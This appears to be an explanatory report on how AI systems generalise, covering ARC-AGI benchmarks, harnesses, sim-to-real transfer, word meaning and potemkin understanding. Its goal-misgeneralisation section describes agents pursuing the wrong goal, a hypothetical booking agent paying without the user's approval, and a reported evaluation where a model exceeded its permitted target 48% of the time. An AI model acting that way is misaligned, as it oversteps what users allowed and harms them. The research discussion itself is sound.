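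Situations can be new to an agent in different ways. A familiar calendar open on a different month is a new example of a known kind. A site with both a calendar and a seat map is a new combination if the agent has only seen the two separately, and sentences can likewise combine known words in new ways. An airline that sells its seats by auction presents a new kind of task, because the agent must first work out what a good move would be. Held-out test sets mostly contain new examples of known kinds. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, nobody can be sure in which of these ways a given case is new, if at all, so arguments about generalisation often become arguments about what was in the training data.

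### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, put generalisation at the centre of a definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because a developer can buy skill. Given enough practice data, or enough hand-written knowledge about a task, a system can perform extremely well at it and be helpless at anything else. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and its experience. In outline, his formula is

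intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system can't get from the best solution to the training cases alone. Prior knowledge is the share the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose three agents reach the same skill on an unfamiliar booking site, where the skill has a value of 1 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6.

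| Agent | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns after a few bookings | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 |
| Learns after thousands of bookings | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6/1.0 = 0.6 |
| Has code that its developer wrote for this site | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6/1.0 = 0.6 |

The third agent would do best on its first day, but the measure gives the credit to its developer.

Nobody can calculate the real formula, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce a solution, and no general procedure can find that length. It is also hard to decide what to count in the denominator for a language model. If the trillions of words in its training data count as experience, the model looks very inefficient next to a person, though one could argue that evolution supplied people with knowledge too. Learning efficiency matters little to someone who only wants a trip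 booked, because an agent that learned inefficiently can still book the flight. The measure is most useful for predicting how well an agent will perform when the tasks change and no practice data exist.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Along with the paper, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with each cell in one of ten colours. A small invented puzzle in the same style has two worked examples. In the first, a black grid contains an L-shape of four blue cells and one red cell in a corner; in the solution, the L is red and the corner is black. In the second, a green bar and a single yellow cell become a yellow bar. The test grid contains a grey square and a single orange cell, and the answer is an orange square.

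The rule "blue becomes red and green becomes yellow" fits both examples but is useless for grey. The solver has to see objects, notice that one is a single cell, and treat colour as something one object can pass to another. Chollet limited the puzzles to such basic notions, which psychologists call core knowledge, so that nobody would start with more relevant knowledge than anyone else. Giving only a few examples was supposed to equalise experience.

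ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for longer than most AI tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose rules take several steps. Language models without extended reasoning scored 0% at launch (ARC Prize, 2025), and public reasoning systems scored in single digits. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

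The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on the format. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of digits without mentioning ARC or its colour code. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's code. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that succeeded. Each test puzzle is then a new example of a kind of puzzle already seen in training.

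ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The foundation published 25 easier games and kept 110 private. The private games have mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

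The score depends on the number of actions the AI takes. Only moves that affect the game count as actions; thinking doesn't count. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)², with a cap slightly above the human level. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. If the AI matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 15%, even though it completed three of the five levels.

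To set the baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished by number of actions and uses the count in the middle, or just below the middle when the number of finishers is even. The original baseline was stricter, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best of the ten.

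### The scores in 2026

Under the original scoring, the best model in March was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%. After the April revision, it was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%. With five levels per game, an agent would score 0.50% if it finished only the first level of every game and took three to four times as many actions as the baseline. Six months later, the results were very different.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | With the provider's own context management |
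|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in its own shorthand, recording the state of a mechanism and the order in which to change it. When a separate harness let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes in a maze game with guards, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what it saw.

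By November several developers had reached this level. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if the setup was the same. Other models on the list do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but very poorly in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% in the games, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. A model that can find a rule in a few fixed examples evidently can't always find one by experiment.

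*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey written before the full release, took the early results as a sign that systems good at static puzzles cannot learn on their own. In a 2025 preview contest, the best AI entry scored 12.58%, while human players won most of their games. The survey's conclusion was reasonable for the systems of the time but no longer fits the leading ones, at least for games of this sort.

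### What the harness contributes

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 percentage points from a change of harness, with no change to its weights. The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and the brief notes in its replies. It also deleted the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 screens of 64 × 64 cells at one character per cell. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

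Neither setting contains any information about the games, so the model must already have been able to work out unfamiliar rules, and the standard harness kept forcing it to start again. Oddly, Astra scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning effort (17.5%), which fits this explanation. With private reasoning switched off, the model perhaps did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserved. With OpenAI's context management, even the version without reasoning scored 96.7%.

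Other harnesses do contain knowledge about the games. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three public games. Their harness raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it. People had done much of the generalising in advance, and the harness helped only where their strategy fit the game. One can tell the two kinds of harness apart by checking whether the improvement persists on games the designers never saw. OpenAI's context management passes that check, since Astra's 99.9% score was on private games.

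Chollet accepts roughly this distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, provided that the developer states the settings and the cost. ARC Prize still reports the standard score alongside the score from such settings, because a shared setup allows a fair comparison between companies. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

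The higher score is more relevant for predicting how an agent will behave in a product that retains its reasoning. The lower score is arguably the better measure of generalisation, because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the capabilities that the new games would demand, and deciding what to write down is part of coping with a new situation. But the comparison is with people, who remember their thoughts from one move to the next without effort. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly, and nobody would conclude from this that they couldn't learn.

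### The dispute over what the scores prove

ARC Prize had described its games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Critics had already attacked a similar rule for the earlier puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a forum post, points out that some very hard tasks will pass by luck. If only one person in ten could solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers would solve it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. Many games were much easier, with six or more successful testers. Still, OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but one would expect an average below 100%, because testers score nothing for levels they fail to finish.

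The forum writer momom2 complained in *momom2's Shortform* that the scoring guarantees high scores for humans, penalises anything below the human level, and comes close to a pass-or-fail test of matching the best human. The first complaint has some merit, since the baseline comes only from people who succeeded. Calling the test nearly pass-or-fail goes too far, because an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline still gets 25% for the level. Even if the scoring exaggerated the gap in March, it can't explain why the gap closed. With OpenAI's context management, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels.

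A more serious doubt is whether systems have been trained specifically for these games. Chollet's 2019 paper distinguished situations that are new to a system from situations that are also new to its developer. In March 2026 the games were new to both. Since then, every developer has known the format and has been able to train systems on thousands of similar games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 was the first record-holder completed after the format became public. The article calls targeted training a plausible explanation for the record but offers no proof.

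Guanghan Ning tested this with Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, models that it had beaten on ARC-AGI-3 or that weren't far ahead of it elsewhere. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre.

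Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a lower score on one unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games too. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less. Both now accept that Opus 5 generalises better than its predecessor and that its ARC-AGI-3 score probably overstates the improvement. Nobody has settled how far the same applies to the November scores. A second private collection, made by people unconnected to any developer and in an unannounced format, would help more than further results on ARC-AGI-3.

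The scores also cover only one of the resources in Chollet's 2019 definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside a game, but not what it learned beforehand. Astra's result therefore establishes that it learns a new game from very little experience of that game, but not that it is efficient under the full definition, which would count its enormous training against it. The scores also leave out money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

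In the spring, Chollet had told *Fast Company* that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's result, ARC Prize called it a step change but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. This was consistent with its statement at the launch that full marks would not be proof of AGI. The limitation is also real, since a booking site can change its rules halfway through a task and doesn't announce when the user has succeeded.

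### Familiar problems with one thing changed

Researchers can also look for weak generalisation by altering a problem that a model already solves reliably. For example, the smallest value of x + 9/x for positive x is 6, at x = 3. If the question instead requires x to be at least 4, the sum increases with x, so the smallest value is 4 + 9/4 = 6.25. A model that repeats the familiar solution without accounting for the new condition will still answer 6.

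Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this systematically in *MATH-Perturb*. They took 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known collection of competition mathematics and made two versions of each, one in which the usual method still worked and one in which a small edit made it fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the versions where the method failed than on the originals. Some errors came from applying the familiar method without checking that it still worked. But an edited problem can also be harder, so difficulty may explain part of the drop. The fairest comparison is with an equally hard problem that doesn't resemble any well-known one.

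Developers have since replaced the models in that study, and the claim that language models only retrieve known solutions has become hard to defend in mathematics. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. But a model that can solve new problems may still not notice when a familiar one has changed. The Lisbon agent may have seen ten thousand boxes labelled "Add travel insurance" and learned to leave them empty, as the user wants. If a site labels the box "Decline travel insurance" instead, the agent will buy the insurance by leaving it empty. The task is easy once the agent notices the changed word, so a test of difficult reasoning wouldn't catch this mistake.

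### From simulation to reality

Developers often train systems in simulations, where practice is cheap and mistakes do no harm. P then comes from the simulation and Q from the real world, and the difference in performance between them is called the sim-to-real gap. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) contrasts walking with hammering a nail. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and reported that the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering transfers much less well. The floor doesn't move when the robot steps on it, but a hammer moves in the hand, so the simulation has to model the forces and friction accurately. If it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulation.

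Engineers can narrow the gap by training the robot in simulations with many different weights and degrees of friction, in the hope that reality falls within the range. In the terms used above, they widen P to cover Q. This works when they know what to vary, but it works much less well for a rope or a half-full glass of wine, whose behaviour is hard to simulate at all.

Lee applies the same idea to office work. Programming and mathematics have precise rules, so a training environment can reproduce them almost perfectly, and AI has advanced fastest in these fields. Most other professions involve clients, colleagues and events outside the computer, which are nearly impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in those professions in 2027 or 2028.

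The argument explains the uneven progress well. Suppose a developer trains the Lisbon agent to negotiate with simulated hotel staff, played by another language model. The simulated staff answer every question politely and within seconds. A real hotel might reply two days later, answer one of two questions and attach last year's price list. An agent that never had to chase a reply in training may misjudge when to give up. But Lee's conclusion about dates depends on how much agents need such practice. Language models start with an enormous amount of text that real clients and colleagues wrote, while walking robots had no equivalent. Companies can also learn from agents already at work. Astra's performance on private games suggests that some skills at learning new rules carry over even when the exact task was not simulated, though whether they carry over from games to dealing with people is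 an open question.

### Learning on the job

No developer can foresee every situation, so an agent should ideally get better at a job by doing it. Continual learning in the strict sense changes the model's weights after release. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, where an update that improves one ability damages others because they depend on the same weights. An airline agent that trains every night on the day's refund disputes might be worse at seat maps by the end of the month. Companies also have reason to be cautious, because a model whose weights change every day is no longer the model they tested.

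Test-time training, which changes a model's weights during use, can help a model handle unfamiliar tasks. The winning team in the foundation's 2025 contest combined it with synthetic training puzzles and reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. However, contest entries typically change the weights for one puzzle at a time, so the model adapts to each puzzle without accumulating experience as a person does over a career.

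Most agents keep their weights fixed and learn by storing information in the harness. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that revises its own notes during a game. A component called the Refiner reviews the notes at regular intervals, as well as after each new level and each defeat. Every note has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something the agent has repeatedly confirmed. Without these ratings, the agent might write "the red block is deadly" after one unlucky move, later read this as fact, and avoid the only route to the goal for the rest of the game.

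ARC-AGI-3 rewards learning from one level to the next, but agents start each game afresh. To measure learning on the job, researchers would need to follow an agent for longer. They could give the Lisbon agent 100 real bookings in random order and compare its success on the first 20 and the last 20. Running a second copy, with its memory cleared before each booking, would show how much of any improvement came from experience. If the first copy improved from 50% to 80% and the second stayed at 50%, the notes were helping. Testing both copies on hotel complaints afterwards would show whether the experience helped with anything besides booking.

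### When skills carry over and the goal does not

A system can keep all its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past pits and monsters to reach a coin.

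Researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for getting a coin, which was at the far right-hand end of every training level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over the pits and dodged the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The expected-error formula shows why no ordinary test would have revealed this. Let R₁ be the reward for getting the coin and R₂ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. The two are always equal on the training distribution P, so an agent gets the same score whichever it pursues, even on an unlimited number of held-out levels from P. Only a distribution that includes levels with the coin away from the right-hand end can show which one the agent pursues. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

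"Goal" may be the wrong word, since the network may have learned only a habit of moving right, but this makes no difference to the person who wanted the coin. The agent could still find its way through difficult levels after it had stopped doing what its designers intended. If its skills had also failed to generalise, it would not have got far.

Better generalisation of skills can therefore make a system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal, so it doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the Lisbon agent trained on thousands of simulated bookings in which the user approved every payment. Pursuing "complete the booking" would have earned the same reward as pursuing "complete the booking if the user approves". On a real site, the card details are already stored and the user hasn't answered the request for approval. An agent that learned the first goal, and is good at unfamiliar websites, will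 work out how to pay without approval.

Language models have an advantage over the CoinRun agent because people can tell them the goal in words. The CoinRun agent learned only from rewards, so it could not find out that the coin mattered. But a model can understand an instruction correctly and still not follow it when training has rewarded something else. OpenAI built an evaluation in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The causes may differ from those in CoinRun, but Sol's result is a clear case of a highly capable model exceeding its limits. Though Astra's result is encouraging, it is an average over the cases OpenAI thought of including, so it is an estimate of err_P and leaves the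 same uncertainty about every situation outside P.

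## Language: from words to concepts to rules

Suppose someone tells an agent with access to their cloud drive, "delete the old drafts, but nothing shared". The agent has to work out which files "drafts" refers to, decide what makes a draft old, combine the request with its exception, and keep to that exception while it works. A mistake at any of these steps can delete a file the user wanted to keep. A single rating for language, like the OECD's, can't show which step failed, so researchers test words, concepts and rules separately.

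### How a model represents words

A language model receives the word "drafts" as one or two tokens and looks up a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each. The model learns by predicting text, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The linguist J. R. Firth expressed this idea in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

A simplified version with invented counts shows how this works. Suppose we count how often three words occur near "edited", "final" and "peeled".

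| Word | Near "edited" | Near "final" | Near "peeled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| draft | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| version | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| banana | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. To calculate it, we multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "draft" and "version" this gives (8 × 6 + 6 × 7)/(10 × 9.22) ≈ 0.98, and for "draft" and "banana" it gives 6/(10 × 9.06) ≈ 0.07. The counts alone place "draft" close to "version", without a definition of either word.

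One vector per word isn't enough, because "draft" means different things in "draft contract" and "draft beer". Later layers therefore combine the vectors of nearby tokens, much as they do with the patches of an image, so the same word gets a different representation in each sentence.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested how closely the resulting vectors match human categories. They took 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in the 1970s. For each of more than 40 models, they used an algorithm to group the items by the closeness of their vectors. Agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 for their best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

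Model size made surprisingly little difference. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, systems from 2013 and 2014 that give each word one fixed vector, came close to the best scores of much newer models. Patterns of word use evidently contain enough information to recover the rough boundaries of everyday categories. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this amounts to knowing what the words mean.

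### Whether the words refer to anything

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Symbol grounding is the link between a word and the thing or experience it stands for. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry would lead only to more Chinese symbols, so the learner would never find out what any of them stands for. Harnad argued that manipulating symbols alone could not create that link.

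His solution was to connect a few basic words to the senses and define the rest in terms of them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, once told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise the first zebra they see. The example also shows the weakest point in his argument: if most words can get their meaning from other words, it is unclear how many must be connected to the senses directly, and an encoder that can recognise horses and stripes in photographs might supply that connection.

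In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs expressions (E) with what speakers intend to communicate (I). Text contains examples of E but not of I, so they concluded that a model trained only on text can't learn the relation between the two.

They illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, studies the patterns in the messages for a long time, and then cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for advice on building it, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is. It also can't help when she later writes that a bear is attacking her, says she has some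 sticks, and asks what to do.

The octopus argument has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller gave a similar message about a bear to GPT-2, and its continuations were useless, but current chatbots give sensible advice on bears. The octopus had only heard two people chatting, whereas a language model has learned from text by thousands of people who have met bears or studied them. Bender and Koller can reply that the model succeeds only because somebody has already described the situation, not because it understands. But then the argument predicts failure only in situations unlike any that people have written about. It also covers only models trained on text alone, and many agents also learn from images and the results of their own actions.

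In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, that is, from its relations to other concepts. They reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives *justice*, *prime number* and *quark* as examples of concepts that nobody grounds directly in perception. A model can learn the relations between concepts from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that a model's architecture and training data alone are not enough to tell whether it has learned them, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

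This reply is weakest for words whose role in language doesn't determine what they refer to. Suppose somebody swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written. A model trained on those texts would learn the same relations between words with the two labels exchanged, including the "fact" that most people write with their left hand. No text would reveal the swap, but the user would notice as soon as the agent clicked the left button instead of the right one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that even theories that base meaning on inference require some interaction with the world, such as pointing at a cat and calling it a cat.

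Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that vectors raise the same problem as Harnad's symbols. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: links to things in the world, to perception and movement, to other words, to the shared understanding of two speakers, and to a store of facts. They consider the first, reference, central. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it has the right causal history with that thing, which training on human feedback can provide. If raters reward correct answers about Lisbon, training preserves the internal states that carry accurate information about Lisbon because they carry it. They also argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A camera adds a second stream of data, but a network could learn the patterns in that stream without its states referring to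 anything.

The account's weak point is its reliance on raters, who reward answers they believe to be correct. When they are wrong or easily impressed, training may favour states that track their opinions instead of the facts. The account also implies that a model might gain reference through a relatively short final stage of training, even if its answers to many questions barely change.

Another reply is that people refer to many things they have never encountered. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that we can talk about the mathematician Peano because we belong to a community with a history of using his name, and that language models may inherit this ability from the same community. But it is hard to decide whether a model belongs to the community or only reproduces what its members write. About half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed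 in 2022 agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Part of this dispute is a practical matter for an agent on a cloud drive. The agent calls a tool that lists the files with their identifiers, and the identifier it chooses determines which file is deleted. This connects its words to particular things, however philosophers classify that connection, but the agent can still choose the wrong things. If the user also has an email account with a "Drafts" folder, the agent may delete 200 unsent emails instead of the documents. A colleague who had spent the morning helping to tidy up the documents would have known which drafts the user meant.

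### From a definition to a concept

Once the agent is looking at the right files, it has to decide which are old drafts. It may be able to define a draft as a preliminary version of a document, but having the concept also requires recognising drafts that don't have "draft" in their names and telling a superseded version from an unfinished one.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The paper argues that exams work for people because people get concepts wrong in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. To formalise this, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible haiku. An interpretation of the concept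 is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a keystone if only people with the correct interpretation can answer all of them correctly.

Models may misunderstand concepts in ways no person would. A model could then answer every question in a keystone correctly even though its interpretation differed from f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A good exam result would then still predict good results on similar exams, but not correct use of the concept elsewhere.

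The study covered 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training cutoffs. Economics students wrote examples for game theory, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from an online forum for signs of bias.

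The headline failure rate of 0.55 for judging examples means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. Random guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing equal 1.

| Model | Wrong when judging examples | Wrong when writing examples | Wrong when editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
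| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These are high error rates for models that had just given a correct definition, but a missing concept may not explain all of the errors. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't. Many people can recognise a sonnet but can't write one. Rhyme is also unusually hard for a system that receives text as tokens, without the sound of the words. Failing to write a rhyme is therefore weaker evidence of a missing concept than failing to recognise an instance of the sunk cost fallacy.

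The study also lacks a measured human baseline for the same tasks, which it needs because its central claim is that defining a concept correctly guarantees much less about a model than about a person. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the other questions people would get wrong. Their check on the keystone is more convincing. When they required models to judge several examples correctly as well as give the definition, performance on further examples improved only modestly.

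They also tested whether models agree with themselves. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate session, judged what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and the small reasoning model o3-mini in only about 1.5%. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. By that test's standard, o3-mini's grades were wrong 33% of the time and GPT-4o's 23%. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. They don't, so some of the errors probably come from the tests themselves, for instance when a model asked to write a slightly wrong answer accidentally writes a correct one.

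Developers have replaced all of these models. The closest newer result comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), which reports OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to induce errors. With little time to reason, GPT-5.6 Terra made errors on 53.6% of the prompts and GPT-6.1 Terra on 16.7%. GPT-6.1 Terra's rate fell to 4.3% at maximum reasoning effort. The prompts don't test the 32 concepts, and OpenAI chose them itself. Still, the results suggest that newer models make far fewer errors of some kinds, and that the error rate depends heavily on how long a model reasons.

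Concepts also have an internal structure that a definition leaves out. For instance, people consider a robin a better example of a bird than an ostrich. Shani and colleagues compared such judgements with the models' input vectors and found only a weak relation. For most models, the rank correlation was below 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Item | People's ranking as a bird | Model's ranking |
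|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 3 |
| Sparrow | 2 | 4 |
| Owl | 3 | 1 |
| Ostrich | 4 | 2 |
| Bat | 5 | 5 |

The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 16/(5 × 24) = 0.2. The model correctly ranks the bat last but ranks the ostrich above the robin as an example of a bird.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of compression. They score a set of categories by adding its complexity, the number of bits an item's category provides about which item it is, to a weighted measure of how spread out each category is. For example, eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. A lower score means the categories are more efficient. The models' groups scored lower than human categories, and the researchers conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve useful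 nuance. But the formula measures spread in the model's own vector space, and the grouping algorithm is designed to minimise that spread, which gives the models' groups a built-in advantage. The study shows that models and people organise these words differently, but its explanation of why is less certain.

The typicality result also concerns vectors for isolated words at the start of the network. A model might still answer as people do if asked which bird is more typical. Shani and colleagues needed access to the vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

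Developers can look inside their own models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features (patterns of activity inside the network) for smallness and oppositeness that were active in all three languages, along with others specific to each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question. This is good evidence that the features help produce the answer.

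It is also the kind of evidence Piantadosi and Hill called for, because it concerns relations between internal states. If the model had only memorised separate patterns for each language, a change to shared features should not have had the same effect in all three. However, the researchers studied a simplified copy of the network and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A shared feature for smallness also doesn't guarantee that the model applies the concept correctly in unusual cases.

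The agent on the cloud drive can fail in this way. It correctly defines an old draft as a version that a later one has replaced, but then deletes a half-written contract because nobody has opened the file for two years. The contract is old and it is a draft, but there is no later version, so the user loses the only copy. Asking the agent for a definition beforehand would not have revealed the problem. The user would have had to ask about that contract or one like it.

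### Inferring a rule and applying it

An agent may have to infer a rule from examples or apply a rule given in words to new cases. Both depend on compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts by applying the rule that combines them. For example, someone who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice" and "don't dax".

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands and the actions that carry them out. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Neural networks trained on a random selection of the commands got over 99% of the others right. In another test, the networks were trained on "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of the other verbs. They then got only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. They had learned to handle the combinations they had seen, but had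 not learned a rule for "twice" that applies to any verb.

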